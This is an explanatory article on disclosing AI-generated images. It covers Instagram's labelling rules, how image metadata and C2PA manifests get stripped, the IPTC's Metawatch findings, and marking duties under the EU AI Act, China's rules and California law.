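In mid-2024, Instagram's help page required users to label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio made with AI, but not images. This was still true in August 2026. On 2 December 2026, Meta extended the requirement to realistic images. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Instagram and Facebook will limit the reach of unlabeled posts and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule. Minor AI edits and obviously unreal content, such as cartoons, are exempt.

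Instagram now warns people before they post if a file's metadata contains signals of AI use, according to *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026). The warning should help people who didn't know about the rule or forgot to add a label. It won't reach someone who has deleted the metadata, unless Instagram detects the AI use in another way.

The rule also makes mistakes more harmful to photographers. In 2024, a photographer whose picture wrongly received an AI label got a misleading notice, but if Instagram now mistakes a real photo for undisclosed AI content, the photographer can also lose part of the audience. Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*), and creators can ask for a review.

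## How the value is lost from images, and what the law requires

Stripping is the loss or removal of metadata when someone processes, uploads or copies a file. It often happens by accident during ordinary image handling. In the September 2026 platform test, most of the original signals seemed to be missing from the files that the researchers downloaded again. The same thing happens to images on news sites and in online shops.

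### How stripping happens

A news site rarely sends readers the file the photographer delivered. Its content management system makes smaller versions for the home page, the article and the phone layout. A content delivery network (CDN), which stores copies of the site's images on servers near readers, may then resize them again. Each time, the software decodes the image into pixels, calculates a smaller version and saves it as a new file. The original's metadata headers reach the new file only if the software copies them. Upload pipelines on social platforms can lose metadata in the same way.

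Wetpixel's *IPTC releases study about metadata stripping* (2016) reports that the IPTC tested 15 social media sites and found that ten removed at least some metadata from images that users downloaded. In some cases the metadata survived if the image kept its original size but disappeared if the site resized it. Michael Steidl, then the IPTC's managing director, thought that the operators of some sites might not know their software was removing metadata.

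A C2PA manifest is harder to keep than an XMP field. Software that resizes an image can copy the XMP text into the new file, and the source-type value will still be correct. But if it copies the manifest, the hash inside won't match the new file. The resizing service would have to sign a new manifest that links to the old one, which would require a certificate and software that supports C2PA.

A screenshot is a new file, so it loses both records at once.

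People sometimes strip metadata deliberately, because it makes files larger and can reveal where a photographer lives or where a journalist met a source. In other cases, software discards it by default, without anyone having decided to remove it.

The IPTC has campaigned against stripping metadata from images since 2011. Its *About Metawatch* (2026) argues that photographers lose their credit, agencies lose their licensing terms and readers lose information that would help them judge a picture. The IPTC accepts that sites may want to strip metadata from small images to save bandwidth, but asks them to keep it on larger ones.

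The usual reasons for stripping metadata, privacy and file size, are weak for the source type. The full identifier for trainedAlgorithmicMedia is only 70 characters long and doesn't identify anyone. A site worried about privacy can delete the GPS coordinates from the open metadata and keep the source type. File size is a stronger reason to strip a manifest, which also has to hold signatures and certificates.

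### Why a missing value proves little

An image with no source-type value might be a photograph from a camera that doesn't write one, an AI image from a generator that doesn't write one, or an AI image that lost the value after it was generated.

Suppose an image is equally likely to be a photograph or AI-generated, no photograph carries an AI value, and nine in ten AI images reach viewers without one. Finding no AI value should then lower the estimated chance that the image is AI-generated from 50% to only about 47%. If just one in ten AI images arrived without the value, the chance would fall to about 9%. A missing value would therefore be useful evidence only if nearly all generators wrote the value and nearly all websites kept it.

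### Metawatch

Since June 2026 the IPTC has run a monthly crawler called Metawatch, which checks how much metadata is left in the images that major publishers put online. The 1 November run covered 7,350 images from 477 publishers, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026). Only 9.9% of the images had any IPTC metadata, and 0.54%, or about 40 images, had C2PA data. The crawler found no IPTC metadata in the images from 377 publishers, nearly four in five.

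The crawler takes up to 20 recent articles from each site and downloads only the lead image from each article. The IPTC considers lead images the most likely to come from an agency with their credits intact, so the other pictures on these sites may well have less metadata.

An image gets 25 points for each of these fields that isn't empty: creator, copyright, caption and credit line. An entry of "AP" therefore gets as many points as the photographer's name. The average score in November was 5.1 out of 100.

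The crawler also checks for Digital Source Type but gives no points for it. The four scored fields also count if they are in the IPTC's older format, which has no source-type field, so an image could get full marks after losing its source-type value. An image whose only metadata was the value trainedAlgorithmicMedia would score zero.

Metawatch checks only the delivered file, so its results can't always show whether a CDN removed the metadata or nobody added it. Some publishers also serve different content to crawlers than to readers. The low figures still show that a reader who downloads a news photo will usually find no metadata in it, whatever the reason.

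In 2018 the company IMATAG found credit or copyright information in 8% of editorial images. Using the same definition, the IPTC found it in 7.7% in September 2026. The share of images with no embedded metadata at all was 80% in the first study and 89.3% in the second. The two studies sampled images differently.

Individual publishers have changed a lot, in both directions. USA Today went from 0% of images with a credit in 2019 to 95% in September 2026, while the Washington Post went from 31% to none. So a large news publisher can keep metadata if it chooses to, but it can also lose it again. Over the first four Metawatch runs, nine publishers went from keeping no metadata to keeping some, and eighteen did the reverse.

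### Keeping the record or finding it again

The simplest remedy is for every site to preserve the metadata. This needs no new technology for the open field, but it works only if every service that handles the image preserves the metadata too. A publisher can configure its own system correctly and still lose the value at its CDN. Preserving metadata also doesn't help with screenshots.

An invisible watermark deals with that problem by putting the signal in the pixels. The generator alters the image slightly, in a pattern that a detector can find but people can't see, and the pattern can survive a screenshot or a resize. In the September test, only the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own tools detect survived. A watermark holds much less information than a manifest, but it can include an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. A viewer can recover the manifest this way only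 if the generator added the watermark, the viewer has the right detector and somebody has kept the manifest online.

Fingerprinting leaves the image unchanged. Software reduces the picture to a short description and searches a registry for a match. Unlike C2PA's hash, the description stays almost the same after the image is resized or compressed. As the IPTC (2026) notes, the method requires a registry database, so it can't find an image that nobody registered. It may also return the record of a different picture that looks similar.

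With either method, the recovered manifest describes the image as it was when the software signed it. If someone has since painted a crowd into the background, the manifest won't include that edit.

All of this costs money, and *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that disclosure can conflict with a provider's business interests. It cites reports that OpenAI held back a watermark for ChatGPT in 2024 partly because the watermark might reduce use. The paper also examines 43 American and European bills and laws on the subject, dating from 2022 to the start of 2025, of which only seven had become law.

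### The marking duty in the EU

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to ensure that synthetic images, audio, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

The duty began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, came into force a few days earlier, the law firm Cooley (2026) reports. It gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking requirement, and that deadline has now passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

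In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explains that a provider may use one or more marking techniques, as long as the whole solution meets the four requirements. A mark that nobody can detect doesn't satisfy the law, so the provider must also make available a way to detect it. The Commission accepts metadata alone only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system with built-in AI whose output can't leave the product.

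The duty exempts AI tools that assist with standard editing and those that don't substantially alter the input. The Commission describes standard editing as small changes that don't generate new content, and says an edit goes beyond this if it materially changes the meaning, style or intent.

This legal distinction doesn't quite match the IPTC's terms. A generative denoise filter could reasonably write compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia, but the law probably doesn't require a mark if the photo's content stays the same. A company that uses the IPTC value to decide which images the law covers will therefore mark some unnecessarily. Failing to mark an image that the law covers is a worse mistake. A tool that adds a person to a photo and writes algorithmicallyEnhanced would be using the wrong term, and if it wrote nothing else, it would probably be breaking the law.

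### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify a technique, but a voluntary code gives more detail. According to the European Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code was published on 10 June 2026 and adds no obligations to the Act. A company that doesn't sign the code must still comply with Article 50(2) and show in its own way that it does.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires two layers of marking for images. The first is metadata that records whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated, with a digital signature and, if the system has access to the time, a timestamp. The second is an invisible watermark. Fingerprinting is optional and not enough by itself.

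Metadata can hold more detail than a watermark, but a screenshot removes it. The Code requires the marking and detection tools, taken together, to withstand screenshots, recompression, cropping, printing and scanning as far as technically feasible, and for an image, only the watermark can realistically do that.

Signatories must also make their best efforts not to remove existing metadata from images that users upload to their systems. Suppose a photographer uploads a landscape with a credit line and the value digitalCapture, then asks the AI to remove a tree. The system should keep the credit line but may replace digitalCapture, because the Code allows changes that keep the metadata accurate. Signatories' terms or documentation must prohibit users from deliberately removing the marks, although open-source providers only have to alert users that leaving the marks in place is good practice.

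The rule is much weaker for platforms and search engines, where most people see images. The Code only "encourages" those that sign it to preserve the marks. According to the law firm Covington, the Commission's guidelines also encourage platforms to keep the marks, but don't count platforms that merely distribute other people's content as "deployers" of the AI system. A social network can therefore remove the value, apparently without breaking Article 50(2), even though that article required the generator to write it.

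To make up for this, signatories must offer a detection tool, usually free of charge, for every marking technique they use. The IPTC explains that a fact-checker currently has to upload an image to each company's tool in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They could adopt a shared way to send queries to the right detector, put a public signal in the image that names the detector to use, or build one tool jointly.

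By 18 November 2026 the Code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission (2026), and 103 of them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the section on marking. Only three of the ten AI tools in the September upload test, those from Google, Meta and OpenAI, come from companies that had signed that section. Adobe, Runway and Luma, for example, had not signed it.

### An open XMP value used alone

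The Code's section on marking names neither C2PA nor the IPTC. It requires signed, timestamped and tamper-evident metadata, and the IPTC believes that only C2PA meets this requirement, which rules out even its own open field. In principle another signed format could qualify, but the Code also directs signatories to adopt established metadata standards, so a company's private format would be a poor choice.

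An open XMP value has no signature, so on this reading it can't serve as the first layer. A company that writes the open value and adds a watermark still has only one of the two layers it needs. A non-signatory that relies on the open value alone has a similar problem with the Act itself, because an ordinary resize can remove the value and the Commission accepts metadata without another layer only in closed products.

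Meta signed the Code, but its image in the September test had the open value and no manifest. The researchers' detection tools covered Google's and OpenAI's signals, so they could have missed a watermark of Meta's own. If Meta AI was already on the EU market before August, it still had until December to comply with the law. An image it produces in the EU today with only the open value would fall short of the Code.

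A generator that follows the Code by using C2PA will normally still write the IPTC's term inside a signed manifest.

### China and California

China and California ask for more information than the source-type value contains.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking duty in force | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Information in the mark | That AI generated or altered the content | Content attributes, provider's name or code, content ID | Provider, system and version, time and date, unique ID |
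| Is an open IPTC value enough? | Only in narrow cases, if at all | No | No |
| Platforms | Encouraged to preserve marks | Must check metadata and add a visible label | From 2027, must show provenance data and not knowingly strip it |

China requires both a visible label and an invisible one in the metadata. The IPTC, relaying a report in *China Daily*, said in 2025 that it was unclear which identifiers the rule meant. The IPTC's photo standard has a field for an image identifier, and trainedAlgorithmicMedia could show that AI made the content, but the source type alone doesn't give the provider or the ID. China's national standard GB 45438-2025 settles the format by defining a separate metadata field called AIGC. An image labeled only in IPTC fields would therefore not comply, even if they included both the source type and the provider's name. Files from Kling AI had an AIGC tag in the September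 test.

Chinese platforms must check uploaded files for this metadata and put a prominent label around AI content. The rules also forbid malicious removal of the marks. That wording seems to allow accidental loss during resizing, but the duty to check gives platforms a reason to read the metadata before their pipelines discard it.

California's AI Transparency Act, Senate Bill 942, covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that either contains the details in the table or links to a permanent web page that has them. The disclosure must follow widely accepted industry standards and be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. The source-type value supplies none of the four details. The IPTC's newer AI fields can hold the system and its version, but they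 are too easy to delete. A manifest combined with a watermark fits the law much better.

A second law, Assembly Bill 853 of October 2025, moved the start of the Act from January to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 1 January 2027. Platforms will have to detect provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, tell users that it is available, and, as far as technically feasible, not knowingly strip it. The bill doesn't name the IPTC, but the IPTC is an established standards body and its field is widely used, so there is a good argument that the rule protects the open value too. If so, California would protect the value when an image is uploaded, even though it doesn't accept that value as sufficient from the generator.

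A year later, from 1 January 2028, the same law requires manufacturers to give users of new cameras and phones produced for sale in California the option of including a hidden disclosure in their photographs. If many people leave the option switched on and platforms keep the disclosure, photographs with no record at all will become less common.
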